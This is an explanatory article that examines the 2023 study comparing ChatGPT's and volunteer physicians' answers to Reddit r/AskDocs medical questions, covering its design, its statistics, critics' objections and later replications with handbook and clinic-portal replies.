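# Chatbot versus physician answers to patient questions on a public forum: the 2023 ChatGPT and Reddit study and its replications

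## How the 2023 comparison was set up

*Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) reported that health professionals who read pairs of unsigned answers to 195 medical questions from Reddit preferred ChatGPT's answer to a physician's in 78.6% of their judgements. *JAMA Internal Medicine* published the study on 28 April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to generate replies to what a user types. OpenAI had not developed ChatGPT to give medical advice.

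Seven of the eleven authors worked at the University of California San Diego, and the group included public health researchers, computer scientists and physicians. Ayers and colleagues listed the Burroughs Wellcome Fund, the university's PREPARE Institute and the National Institutes of Health as funders. One author, the physician Michael Hogarth, disclosed that he advised LifeLink, a company that makes health care chatbots.

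The team wanted to study the messages that patients send to their own doctors. They could not use those messages, so they used patient questions from a public forum on Reddit, and much of the study's design follows from that choice.

### The inbox problem

Many American clinics offer patients a portal, a secure website where they can write to their doctor. Clinic staff answer these messages from an inbox in the electronic health record, the software that holds the patient's chart. Holmgren, Downing and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the impact of the COVID-19 pandemic*, studied usage data from 366 health systems from December 2019 to December 2020. Messages from patients rose to 157% of their pre-pandemic average, and each additional message was associated with 2.32 more minutes of work in the record per day. Christopher Longhurst, the chief medical officer of UC San Diego Health, co-wrote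 both this paper and the 2023 study.

Physicians were also reporting more burnout. Shanafelt, West and colleagues (2022), in *Changes in Burnout and Satisfaction With Work-Life Integration in Physicians*, surveyed 2,440 US physicians around the end of 2021 and found that 62.8% had at least one sign of burnout, up from 38.2% in 2020. The survey measured burnout from every cause during the pandemic, so it cannot show how much of the rise came from inbox messages. The American Medical Association, in *Phone calls stable, but patient portal messages keep piling up*, described a study in which phone calls to clinics settled down after the first phase of the pandemic but portal messages did not. The study also cited earlier evidence linking time spent on inbox messages with burnout.

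Clinics could already cope with patients' messages by limiting notifications, charging for replies or handing the messages to staff with less training. Ayers and colleagues thought each of these risked cutting patients off from good care, and they cited evidence that patients send fewer messages when they learn they might be charged. They were most concerned with messages that ask for medical advice, which take more skill and time to answer than a request for an appointment. They proposed that a chatbot could draft replies for a clinician to correct and send. Aaron Goodman, an author who works in blood and marrow transplantation, said "ChatGPT is a prescription I'd like to give to my inbox" in the Qualcomm Institute's *Study finds ChatGPT outperforms physicians in providing high-quality, empathetic advice*.

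Message volume has kept growing since, from 0.99 portal messages per patient in 2020 to 2.50 in 2025, according to a study of 140 million patient records by Jane Long and colleagues (reported in HealthDay, 2026). NYU Langone Health, where Long's team works, says this kind of digital contact has added to office visits rather than replacing them.

### Why the team went to Reddit

American privacy law prevented Ayers and colleagues from running the most obvious test, which was to have ChatGPT answer real portal messages and compare its answers with what the doctors wrote. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) restricts what health care organisations may do with information that identifies a patient, and ChatGPT did not comply with its rules at the time. The team considered removing identifying details from the messages, but a medical question consists largely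 of personal details, and they feared that removing them would change the question and therefore ChatGPT's answer.

The team also wanted public data because anyone can check or repeat a study that uses it, which is part of why so many replications and critiques followed. The work was somewhat urgent too, since press reports suggested that physicians had begun using chatbots in their practices without evidence on how well the chatbots worked. The team chose r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where patients ask medical questions in public and physicians answer them.

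The team's statements differ on how well the forum represents a clinic's inbox. In the Qualcomm Institute announcement, members of the team said the exchanges reflected their clinical experience, but in the paper they called the use of forum exchanges the study's main limitation.

### The forum and its rules

Reddit consists of communities called subreddits, each with its own subject and moderators. The subreddit r/AskDocs opened in July 2013. It is free, anyone can read it, and people post under pseudonyms. Ayers and colleagues gave its size as about 474,000 members, while the university's announcement gave 452,000. These figures could both have been right on different dates, because the forum grew from 185,000 subscribers in January 2020 to more than 395,000 members in June 2022.

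Two other studies describe how the forum worked in the years before October 2022. For *Examining Peer-to-Peer and Patient-Provider Interactions on a Social Media Community*, Nobles, Leas and colleagues (2020) collected every post from the forum's opening in 2013 to the end of 2018. Three of the four researchers, including Ayers, later worked on the 2023 study. Gupta's *AskDoc* (2025) covers January 2020 to May 2022, ending a few months before the posts that Ayers's team used.

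The forum's submission rule, which Gupta reproduces, requires posters to give their age, sex, height, weight, race, main complaint and how long it has lasted, existing conditions, current medications with doses, and whether they drink, smoke or use drugs. Many posters leave some of this out, most often race. Skin problems were the most common topic in Nobles and colleagues' data, and these posts often included a photograph. One poster asked for a second opinion on a cluster of painful bumps for which a clinician had prescribed an antibiotic cream. A physician on the forum recognised shingles and urged treatment, and the poster later confirmed that a doctor seen in person had agreed. Other people asked about subjects they found hard to raise face to face, such as sexually transmitted infections or drug use, or wanted to know whether a symptom was worth the price of an emergency visit.

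People who ask questions on the forum are younger than the patients at most clinics. Among posts that gave an age, Gupta found that 70% were about people aged 20 to 39 and about 8% were about people aged 40 or over.

Anyone may reply to a question, qualified or not. Physicians can send the moderators a medical ID, a diploma or some other proof to have a tag, or "flair", put beside their username. Nobles and colleagues noted that, as of January 2020, nobody continuously rechecked these credentials, and physicians chose the wording of their own tags, so a dermatologist might appear as "dermatologist" or simply as "physician". In Fierce Healthcare's *SXSW26* (2026), Reddit's director of health, Jessica Calef, said that health communities across the site typically require clinicians who deal with patients to show moderators their medical licence. A tag is therefore decent evidence that the writer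 has a medical qualification, but weaker evidence that they practise in the field the question is about.

The physicians who answer are volunteers, and there are few of them. In the first five and a half years, 356 physicians wrote 12% of all comments, an average of more than 230 each, and a post had about an 11% chance of getting a reply from a physician. In 2020 to 2022, 1,641 physicians wrote about 30% of comments, though Gupta found that half of all posts in that period received no reply from anyone. The 2023 study could use only questions that a physician had answered, so its sample is limited to those a volunteer had the time and inclination to take up.

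### The procedure, step by step

The unit of the study was the exchange, meaning one patient's question and a physician's reply to it. Based on a power calculation, Ayers and colleagues aimed for 200 exchanges, which would give them an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 10 percentage points (45% against 55%) between the two kinds of answer. They ended up with 195, drawn at random from October 2022. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so the physicians could not have used it to write their replies. They also could not have known that anyone would later grade their replies.

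The team kept the full title and text of each question, which together averaged 180 words. They used physicians' replies as the benchmark for the chatbot's answers, and excluded replies from nurses, other professionals and lay members because they expected physicians' answers to be generally better. They kept only the first physician reply to each question. In 182 of the 195 exchanges it was the only one, and including the second replies from the other 13 gave nearly identical results.

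On 22 and 23 December 2022, the team pasted the full text of each question into ChatGPT and saved the response. They opened a fresh session for each question because a chatbot's answer can depend on earlier messages in the same conversation. ChatGPT accepted only text at the time, so the team left out any photographs. The study's scores apply to the underlying model, GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. Current models could do better or worse on the same questions.

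The team then blinded the graders, meaning they hid which answer came from which source, so that opinions about chatbots or doctors would not bias the scores. They deleted phrases that would have given the chatbot away, such as a statement that the writer was an artificial intelligence. They then put the two answers in random order and labelled them "response 1" and "response 2".

The graders were five licensed health professionals, all of whom were also authors on the paper. Between them, they worked in pediatrics, geriatrics, internal medicine, oncology, infectious disease and preventive medicine. Three of the five judged each of the 195 exchanges, for a total of 585 evaluations, and the 78.6% is a share of that total.

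Each grader saw the patient's question alongside both answers, with instructions to read everything before judging. The grader first chose the better response, then rated each response on two five-point Likert scales. The options for "the quality of information provided" were very poor, poor, acceptable, good and very good. For "the empathy or bedside manner provided" they were not empathetic, slightly empathetic, moderately empathetic, empathetic and very empathetic. The team converted the ratings to numbers from 1 to 5 and averaged the three graders' scores for each response.

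Researchers commonly average ratings this way when there is no correct answer to check them against. Ayers and colleagues compared the method to the judging of figure skating. The average represents the graders' consensus, and when they disagree, the scores spread out and the final figures become more uncertain. Averaging assumes that the steps of the scale are evenly spaced, so that moving from "poor" to "acceptable" counts as much as moving from "good" to "very good". Researchers often make this assumption with Likert scales, although it is only roughly true.

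### One exchange from the study

Ayers's team published six of the exchanges, summarising the questions to protect the people who asked them. In one, a person had splashed bleach into an eye, which now felt irritated and dry, and asked whether they risked going blind.

The physician replied in three sentences, about 30 words in total. The physician told the poster that they would probably be fine, advised flushing the eye whenever a chemical or foreign object gets in, and gave a number for Poison Control.

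ChatGPT's answer was more than 200 words long and did not mention Poison Control. It began with sympathy for the accident, then explained how to rinse the eye by holding it open and letting a gentle stream of water run from the inner corner to the outer for at least 15 minutes, or by using saline if no water was available. It advised immediate medical attention for significant pain, redness or changes in vision, and said artificial tears or a lubricating ointment might be enough if the eye was only dry and irritated. It concluded that blindness was unlikely but that the eye still needed care.

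All three graders preferred ChatGPT's answer. Out of a top mark of 5, they gave it an average of 4.00 for quality, against 3.33 for the physician's, and 4.67 for empathy, against 2.33. The 4.67 means that two graders gave it a 5 for empathy and one gave it a 4. The gap in quality was much narrower, a total of two points across the three graders, and the physician's average was still between "acceptable" and "good". In another of the printed exchanges, about a cough that had lasted three to four weeks, two of the three graders preferred the physician's answer.

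The two bleach answers give the same central advice, which is to rinse the eye and not expect to go blind. But one is about seven times as long, gives instructions rather than a rule, and begins by saying sorry. Any of these differences, alone or in combination, could have influenced the graders. Each is a confound, meaning a difference between the compared answers, other than who wrote them, that could explain the ratings. Blinding doesn't remove confounds, because it hides only the writer's name.

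The most visible confound in the 2023 study is the length of the answers. Another is that the physicians were unpaid volunteers replying to strangers on a public forum. The choice of graders could also have affected the result, because they were health professionals, not patients, and may have recognised a chatbot's style even after telltale phrases were removed. The scales could have affected it too, because they measured empathy with a single rating of a written text and included medical accuracy in a general rating of quality.

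## What the graders preferred and how precise the figures are

The graders chose ChatGPT's answer in 460 of the 585 evaluations and the physician's in the other 125. ChatGPT's preference rate was therefore 78.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 75.0% to 81.8%. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that would capture the true figure in 95% of repeated samples. Ayers and colleagues put the preference at "4 to 1" in their discussion, rounding up from about 3.7 to 1.

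ChatGPT was also rated higher on both scales. The paper gives the shares of high and low scores only as percentages, but each matches a whole number of answers out of 195, so the table also includes the counts.

| Average of three graders, scale of 1 to 5 | ChatGPT | Physicians | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean quality (95% interval) | 4.13 (4.05 to 4.20) | 3.26 (3.15 to 3.37) | 0.87 steps |
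| Quality of 4 or more | 78.5% (153 answers) | 22.1% (43) | 3.6 times as many for ChatGPT |
| Quality below 3 | 2.6% (5) | 27.2% (53) | 10.6 times as many for physicians |
| Mean empathy (95% interval) | 3.65 (3.55 to 3.75) | 2.15 (2.03 to 2.27) | 1.50 steps |
| Empathy of 4 or more | 45.1% (88) | 4.6% (9) | 9.8 times as many for ChatGPT |
| Empathy below 3 | 14.9% (29) | 80.5% (157) | 5.4 times as many for physicians |

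On the graders' scales, the average physician answer was slightly better than "acceptable" for quality, and the average ChatGPT answer was slightly better than "good". For empathy, physicians averaged a little above "slightly empathetic", while ChatGPT averaged between "moderately empathetic" and "empathetic". Fewer than half of ChatGPT's answers scored 4 ("empathetic") or higher, so its lead in empathy is due in large part to the physicians' low scores.

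The paper also describes the physicians' answers as 21% lower in quality and 41% less empathetic. Those percentages depend on the scale starting at 1. If the team had numbered the same five options from 0 to 4, the figures would have been 28% and 57%. The gaps of 0.87 and 1.50 steps would not have changed.

The size of a gap can also be measured by dividing it by the spread of the scores, which gives a standardized mean difference. The paper doesn't report one, but its test statistics imply about 1.3 for quality and 1.9 for empathy. Values above 0.8 are large by a common rule of thumb.

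### What the graders meant by "better"

Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, called the question "Which response is better?" "rather vague" in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study comparing physician and AI chatbot responses*. She said evaluators in her field ask about separate aspects of a text, such as its fluency and informativeness, as well as for an overall score.

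Two of the six exchanges that Ayers's team printed support her view. In one, a runner had hit their head on a metal bar and asked whether to see a doctor. The physician listed warning signs and told the runner to go to the emergency room if any appeared within 24 hours. The graders rated this reply higher for quality on average, 4.67 against 4.33, but all three preferred ChatGPT's answer, which they rated much higher for empathy.

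For the question about a lingering cough, ChatGPT had the higher average on both scales (4.00 against 3.67 for quality and 3.00 against 2.67 for empathy), but two of the three graders preferred the physician's answer. The preference rate is therefore a separate measurement from the two scales. The study didn't collect the graders' reasons for their choices, so explanations of them are mostly guesswork.

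### Where "3.6 times" and "9.8 times" come from

Both ratios depend on a cut-off, because the team counted only answers whose ratings from three graders averaged 4 or more. An answer rated 4, 4 and 3 averages 3.67 and would not count. For quality, 153 of ChatGPT's answers and 43 of the physicians' met the cut-off, a ratio of 3.6. For empathy, the counts were 88 and 9, a ratio of 9.8.

Such a ratio can change a great deal with the cut-off, as it does in the six printed exchanges. ChatGPT's quality averages were 5.00, 4.67, 4.33, 4.00, 4.00 and 4.00, and the physicians' were 4.67, 3.67, 3.33, 3.33, 3.33 and 3.00. The means are 4.33 and 3.56, a gap of less than one step on the scale. With a cut-off at 4, ChatGPT has six good answers and the physicians have one, so ChatGPT has six times as many. With a cut-off at 3.67, the physicians have two and ChatGPT has three times as many. With a cut-off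 at 3, both have six.

The same thing happens in the full sample. If the threshold for quality is 3 ("acceptable") instead of 4, 190 of ChatGPT's answers and 142 of the physicians' pass, and the ratio drops from 3.6 to 1.3. The paper instead compares the answers below that threshold, 5 from ChatGPT and 53 from physicians, and reports that unacceptable answers were 10.6 times as common among physicians. Both 1.3 and 10.6 are correct, but they give very different impressions of the gap between ChatGPT and the physicians.

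The empathy ratio of 9.8 is large partly because so few physician answers reached the cut-off of 4. The physicians averaged 2.15 for empathy, and only nine of their answers (4.6%) scored 4 or higher. With so few, a handful of answers either way would change the ratio a lot. The published interval for the 4.6% runs from 2.1% to 7.7%, or from 4 answers to 15. With 4 answers the ratio would have been 22, and with 15 it would have been 5.9. The usual formula for a ratio of two proportions gives a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 19 for the empathy ratio and 2.7 to 4.7 for the quality ratio of 3.6. The paper's main text gives both ratios without an interval.

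The ratios can also mislead about which gap was bigger. The ratio is far larger for empathy than for quality, but the difference in percentage points is smaller (41 against 56). The means are a better guide here because they use every rating and do not depend on a cut-off. The gap in means was larger for empathy, at 1.5 points on a five-point scale.

The paper also mislabels the low empathy scores, calling answers below 3 "less than slightly empathetic" and putting 80.5% of the physicians' answers in that group. On the study's scale, 2 means slightly empathetic and 3 means moderately empathetic, so an answer below 3 is less than moderately empathetic. The difference matters because the physicians' average, 2.15, is above "slightly". All six of the printed physicians' replies scored below 3, but only two scored below 2. The main text does not give the share of all 195 physicians' answers that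 scored below 2, which is the group the paper's wording describes.

### What an average of three graders hides

Ayers's team averaged the scores of three graders, a method they called crowd scoring, because the study had no correct rating to check each score against. Averaging partly cancels out graders' individual quirks, such as strictness or a dislike of bullet points.

Three graders can average 3 by all giving a 3, or by giving a 1, a 3 and a 5. The graders probably disagreed in a similar way about the cough exchange. ChatGPT led there by only one point in total on each scale, so one grader who scored it much higher could have produced the lead even if the other two preferred the physician.

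As the team pointed out, disagreement among graders widens the confidence intervals. Real differences in answer quality widen them too, and the averages alone don't show how much each contributes. Researchers usually address this by reporting an agreement statistic, but the main text of the 2023 study doesn't include one.

Many later studies have the same gap. *Assessing the information quality of AI-generated patient educational materials for diabetes*, a scoping review, found an agreement statistic in only 10 of 24 studies. The CHART Collaborative (2025), in *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, has since set out what such papers should report. One research team's completed checklist, *Appendix A. CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram*, includes items on the number and characteristics of the evaluators, whether they were blinded, and the ground truth or reference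 standard. The team answered "N/A" to the last item because it had no reference standard either.

*Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a study with a similar design, gives some idea of how well clinicians agree on this kind of task. Six senior British diabetes specialists graded 288 answers to questions about glucose readings. Half the answers came from a GPT-5.1-based system and half from the specialists themselves, and three specialists graded each answer without knowing its source. The team measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when graders give identical scores and about 0 when their scores are unrelated. For single graders, it was 0.27 for overall quality, 0.32 for empathy and 0.09 for clinical accuracy.

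Averaging several graders' scores makes them more reliable. If single graders correlate at ρ, the average of three has a reliability of 3ρ / (1 + 2ρ). A correlation of 0.27 gives 0.53, which is what Guo and colleagues found for their three-grader averages. The reliability of the averages was 0.59 for empathy and only 0.22 for clinical accuracy.

If the graders in the 2023 study agreed about as well, then around half of the variation in their averaged scores came from differences between the answers and the rest was noise. Most of that noise averages out when 195 answers are compared with 195 others, but the scores for any single exchange, such as the one about bleach in the eye, are only a rough guide. Averaging the graders' scores also inflates the standardized differences of 1.3 and 1.9 given above, because it shrinks the spread that the gap is divided by. With a correlation of 0.3 between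 graders, the equivalent figures for single ratings would be about 1.0 and 1.4. Those are still large, and they are fairer to compare with results from studies that used one grader per answer.

An agreement statistic for the preferences would have needed careful reading. Kappa, the usual choice, measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, so it can be low even when graders often agree, if nearly all of them prefer the same side. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared simulated patients in 41 scenarios and mostly favoured one simulator. Kappa was −0.06, which could be misread as no agreement at all, although the physicians agreed on a substantial share of the scenarios.

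The 2023 preferences were also lopsided. Two graders who each picked ChatGPT 78.6% of the time, regardless of the question, would still agree on 66% of questions. In the six printed exchanges, the graders were unanimous on four and split two to one on the other two, which gives a kappa of 0.2. There are only six of these exchanges, and the team chose them as illustrations, so they can't settle how closely the graders agreed, but they are consistent with modest agreement.

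### The margin of error on 78.6%

The simplest confidence interval for a percentage is calculated as if every judgement were independent. The standard error is √(0.786 × 0.214 / 585), or about 1.7 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of 78.6% gives 75.3% to 81.9%, very close to the published 75.0% to 81.8%. The team did its analysis in the statistical program R, whose standard test for a proportion uses a slightly different formula. For 460 out of 585, that test gives the published limits to one decimal place. The team therefore appears to have treated the 585 evaluations as independent.

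The 585 judgements weren't quite independent, because three graders judged each question. If a physician's reply was unusually thin, all three would tend to choose ChatGPT, and the second and third judgements would add less information than the first. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgements per question and ρ is the correlation between them. Dividing 585 by the design effect gives the number of independent judgements that would provide the same information, and the confidence interval widens by the square root of the design effect.

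With three judgements per question and an assumed correlation of 0.3 between them, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6. The interval becomes 74.4% to 82.8%, about a percentage point wider at each end than the simple interval.

| Assumed correlation | Design effect | Equivalent independent judgements | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 585 | 75.3% to 81.9% |
| 0.15 | 1.3 | 450 | 74.8% to 82.4% |
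| 0.3 | 1.6 | 366 | 74.4% to 82.8% |
| 1 | 3.0 | 195 | 72.8% to 84.4% |

The 0.3 comes from studies like Guo and colleagues', which measured agreement on scores. Agreement on a choice between two answers could differ, and it may well be lower, because much of the agreement in their study was about the chatbot's answers being better as a group. Among the chatbot's answers alone, the correlation between graders fell to 0.15. The exact value matters little, though, as the last row of the table shows. Even if the three graders had always voted the same way, leaving only 195 separate judgements, the result would be about eight standard errors away from an even split.

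The intervals for quality and empathy don't have this problem. The team first averaged the three graders' scores for each answer, so the calculation used 195 rather than 585.

The team's target of 200 exchanges, meant to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, is harder to explain. The textbook formula for comparing two separate groups gives about 390 answers in each. Munnee, Malumi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, also planned for a 10-point difference and calculated that they needed 388 per group. They acknowledged that their calculation assumed independent answers, although each of their 36 health workers in Lagos had written 30 of them, and they called the target a minimum. The small target mattered little in the 2023 study because the split was 78.6% to 21.4%, a difference nearly six times as large as the team had planned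 for.

The same graders would almost certainly have preferred ChatGPT by a clear majority on another 195 questions from the same forum, so chance in which questions were drawn does not explain the result.

### Five graders

All of these intervals reflect how the results could vary with different questions but not with different graders, and the study had only five graders.

Radiologists have thought about this problem for longer, because they often test a new kind of scan by having a few doctors read many images. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, distinguish between fixed and random readers. If the readers are treated as fixed, the conclusions apply to new cases judged by those same people. Treating them as a random sample extends the conclusions to similar readers, but requires an estimate of how much readers differ from one another.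 Hillis and Schartz advise at least four readers for this, and preferably more. The published interval for the 78.6% treats the graders as fixed.

Adding cases does not always make up for a shortage of readers. In Hillis and Schartz's worked example on scans for tears in the aorta, a study with six readers needs 170 cases to detect a given difference between two types of scan. With five readers it needs 213, and with three, even 2,000 are not enough.

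*Evaluation of deep‐learning image reconstruction for chest CT examinations* also relied on five observers, and it reports the analysis with and without treating them as a random sample. Treating them as a random sample widened the intervals, and two of the differences at the full radiation dose were no longer significant. Nearly all the differences at the lower dose remained significant.

A similar calculation is possible for the 2023 study, but it needs a made-up figure for how much the graders differed, because the main text doesn't give each grader's preference rate. If the five rates had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and each grader judged the same number of questions, an interval meant to cover similar clinicians in general would run from about 66% to 91%, roughly four times as wide as the published one. The standard deviation would have to be about 23 points for the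 interval to reach 50%, which would require something like one grader choosing ChatGPT 45% of the time and another choosing it every time. The direction of the result would therefore probably hold for other clinicians like these five, but the figure of 78.6% could easily change by ten points.

Even that calculation assumes that the five graders resemble a random sample of some larger group, when they were the paper's own authors. Ayers has posted the study's data publicly as *Replication Data for: Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence (ChatGPT) Responses to Patient Questions*. If the file lists each grader's scores separately, anyone could replace the assumed correlation and spread with real figures. The data still could not show how patients, or clinicians outside the study, would have chosen. Martyn Thomas, a professor of IT at Gresham College in London, warned in comments collected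 by the Science Media Centre that nobody should assume the results apply to other questions, or to questions "asked differently or evaluated differently".

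## Volunteer replies on Reddit as the measure of physicians

The 78.6% preference rate for ChatGPT could mean that ChatGPT wrote well, that the physicians wrote badly, or some of each. The volunteers on r/AskDocs could not open a medical record or arrange a follow-up, and none had the duty of care that comes with taking someone on as a patient. Several critics thought such replies were a poor measure of how physicians write to patients.

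James Davenport, a professor of information technology at the University of Bath, told the Science Media Centre that the physicians knew anyone could read their answers, while ChatGPT is meant for a conversation with one person. He saw no attempt at empathy in the six physician replies that the paper prints, and called the empathy result "far from being a level comparison".

Mhairi Aitken, an ethics research fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, expected that replies from physicians in actual care settings would probably lead to a different outcome, and said researchers needed that comparison before drawing conclusions about ChatGPT's value in health care. Maria Liakata was concerned that a verified physician may still have little experience or limited English. Graders might mark down an awkwardly written reply for quality, and might also read it as cold. The 2023 paper doesn't describe the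 physicians' specialties, experience or first languages, so readers can't check whether these factors affected the ratings.

The science writer Rebecca Watson, in Skepchick's *Why ChatGPT Won’t Replace Your Doctor Anytime Soon*, thought it obvious that physicians who answer questions for free after a day's work will give quick advice and skip the comforting. She also thought the forum's credential check was easy to cheat, because applicants send a photo of their credentials without showing their face. She recalled someone who had posed as a gynecologist there to get explicit photographs from women.

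Some of the 2023 researchers already had evidence that physicians on this forum wrote tersely. Their earlier study of r/AskDocs, led by Nobles, estimated empathy by measuring how closely a reply matched the poster's use of pronouns, articles and other small words. Physicians scored about two or three points lower than lay commenters on a 100-point scale. In a sample of 20 posts about nail problems, lay comments averaged 43 words and physicians' comments 34. One physician told a poster that an injured nail would not grow back without surgery, which sometimes makes things worse. A lay commenter on the same post described injuring a nail too. The measure is indirect and the gap is small, but the results fit Watson's description of physicians who came to the forum to supply facts.

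Ayers and colleagues conceded much of this, naming their use of forum exchanges as the study's main limitation. They had studied questions in isolation, whereas a physician may draw on a long relationship with the patient, and they did not know how much clinicians personalise their replies. They also noted that patients often write to a clinic for something other than general advice, such as a refill, an earlier appointment or an explanation of their own test results. A volunteer on Reddit can do little about most of these requests.

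### The case for the forum comparison

Nello Cristianini, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Bath, thought the forum made the comparison fair. ChatGPT and the physicians answered the same online questions, with no other information about the patients. If the physicians had also had the patients' charts, better answers from them might only have reflected the extra information.

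ChatGPT did not receive the posters' photographs, so a physician who had seen a picture of a rash had more information and may also have felt less need to explain the answer.

Another merit of the forum replies is that they are real, and the people asking questions were not choosing between Reddit and a long, unhurried consultation. An urgent care centre had told one poster in Nobles and colleagues' data that they might have angioedema, a rapid swelling, and the poster was putting off going to the emergency department because of the cost. For someone in that position, the realistic alternative to ChatGPT is a short reply from a volunteer physician, or none at all.

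The forum is a good benchmark for the help people get there, but a much weaker one for what physicians can do. Cristianini made a similar point, saying that GPT's developers trained it to exchange text, but that this isn't a doctor's natural setting. He remembered his father, a doctor, taking calls in the middle of the night from people who were frightened of dying and needed to hear a doctor's voice.

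JournalFeed's commentary for clinicians, *ChatGPT vs Physician Message Responses*, suggested that a more realistic test would have real patients judge answers to real patients' questions. Later teams have tried parts of this, and have also replaced the forum replies with other writing by physicians.

### A specialist handbook instead of the forum

Physicians had the most favourable conditions in a study from China. *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT with a published handbook for people with inflammatory bowel disease, a group of chronic gut conditions that includes Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis. Eight experienced specialists did most of the work on the book, with contributions from 55 other practitioners and five patients. It drew on seven years of questions from patients and had gone through nine printings.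 Its writers had time to plan and revise, unlike a volunteer replying on Reddit.

In September 2023, the team put the book's 263 questions to GPT-3.5, the same model family that Ayers's team had used. Three specialists and three patients compared each pair of answers without being told which was which. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 48.4% of their 1,578 judgements (95% confidence interval 45.9% to 50.9%), which is consistent with an even split. All six graders chose ChatGPT's answer on 12 questions and the doctors' answer on 17.

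| Mean score, scale of 1 to 5 | 2023 study (forum replies) | Yan and colleagues (handbook answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, physicians | 3.26 | 3.95 |
| Quality, ChatGPT | 4.13 | 3.98 |
| Empathy, physicians | 2.15 | 3.99 |
| Empathy, ChatGPT | 3.65 | 4.06 |

ChatGPT's lead in quality shrank from 0.87 points to 0.03, mostly because the physicians scored higher. Different graders use a scale differently, so small differences between the columns mean little. But more generous grading should have raised both sides' scores by similar amounts, and the physicians' empathy score was 1.84 points higher than in 2023, while ChatGPT's was only 0.41 points higher.

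Yan and colleagues also asked about accuracy and completeness. Accuracy was practically identical, at 4.12 for ChatGPT and 4.11 for the doctors. ChatGPT's one clear advantage was completeness, where it scored 4.21 against the doctors' 3.88.

The paper's text and its reported means disagree on empathy. The text calls ChatGPT's answers "inferior" to the doctors', but the means put ChatGPT slightly ahead. The text also says that the patients found the doctors' answers more empathetic while the specialists saw no difference. But the two groups of graders were the same size, so if the specialists scored both sides about equally and ChatGPT led overall, the patients must have favoured ChatGPT. Either the means or the text must be the wrong way round. The share of answers with high empathy scores (75% for ChatGPT, 72% for doctors) agrees with the means, while the share with low scores very slightly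 favours the doctors. The gap between the means is 0.07 points, compared with 1.50 in the 2023 study, and the team did not count it as significant after correcting for multiple tests.

Patients had helped write the handbook's answers to 20 of the questions, mostly about psychological matters, and these answers did significantly better than ChatGPT's. People who live with a disease may well know what a newly diagnosed person needs to hear, but this subgroup is small, and it differs from the rest of the book in subject matter as well as in who wrote the answers.

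This is a fairly good test of the benchmark because the model family stayed the same, but several other things changed too. The questions and answers were in Chinese and covered one disease, and the questions were general enough to print in a book. The prompting may have helped ChatGPT, because the team asked all the questions in one continuing conversation. They also added up to three clarifying prompts when ChatGPT misread a term, such as the Chinese word for "hormone", which usually means a steroid drug in a bowel disease clinic. Handbook answers were probably also longer than forum replies, so the change in benchmark may have been partly a change in length.

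The choice of graders may have helped the doctors. The three specialists were co-authors, and the authors' affiliations include the hospital and the patient foundation behind the book. Patients could take part only if they had not read the book, but the paper includes no such rule for the specialists, who might have recognised its answers. But recognition can't explain the whole result, because the patients saw no difference in overall quality either.

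Yan and colleagues speculated that ChatGPT would have done much better against doctors from an online community. If they are right, their result is compatible with the 2023 result.

### Replies from working clinics

Few physicians write inbox replies as carefully as they would write a handbook. Aitken had asked for replies from actual patient care, and two American teams later used them.

Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*, used 10 messages that patients had sent to primary care clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Four primary care physicians rated a reworded version of each clinician's real reply, along with answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two models the team had built. The answers were unlabeled and in random order. The physicians tended to agree that ChatGPT's answers were empathetic, responsive,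 accurate and useful as a template. They also found the real replies responsive, but were neutral on their empathy and accuracy and tended to disagree that they were useful.

Ratings based only on wording can miss the clinical work behind a reply, as the real replies printed in the paper show. One patient with back spasms asked for more of a muscle relaxant, and the clinician sent the refill to the pharmacy with a warning about driving. Another clinician stopped a blood pressure drug that seemed to be causing a cough and prescribed a different one. A third checked the patient's latest liver tests before answering a question about a genetic condition. A patient with COVID-19 received only a question about when the symptoms had started, because the answer would determine whether they could have an antiviral drug.

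These data also weaken the idea that the Reddit physicians wrote briefly because they were volunteers. The nearly 500,000 replies that Liu's team collected from Vanderbilt's portal had a median length of 162 characters, or roughly 30 words. The forum physicians in the 2023 study averaged 52 words, and the middle half of their replies ranged from 17 to 62. Clinicians at work, with the patient's chart available, apparently wrote no more than the volunteers. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that primary care physicians spend an hour and a half a day on about 150 inbox messages, or 36 seconds each, although many of those messages are not questions from patients.

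Patients' messages at Vanderbilt were also short, with a median of 210 characters, or about 40 words, while the forum questions averaged 180 words. A chatbot that answers portal messages may therefore have much less to work with than ChatGPT had in the 2023 study. Ayers's team had assumed that questions to a clinic might be longer than those on the forum.

Kaur, Budko and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Responses to Patient Portal Messages Using Generative AI*, tested shorter answers by telling GPT-3.5 to be compassionate and concise, preferably using fewer than 150 characters. They asked 49 primary care clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania to rate 20 replies, each to a different message, with 10 written by GPT-3.5 and 10 by clinicians. GPT-3.5 scored higher for empathy (3.57 against 3.07) and readability (4.50 against 4.13). The differences in relevance and medical accuracy were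 small and not statistically significant.

The empathy gap here was 0.5 points, a third of the gap in 2023. The source of the human replies and the length of the chatbot's answers had both changed, so it is impossible to tell which change narrowed the gap. GPT-3.5 and the clinicians also answered different messages, some of which may have called for more sympathy than others.

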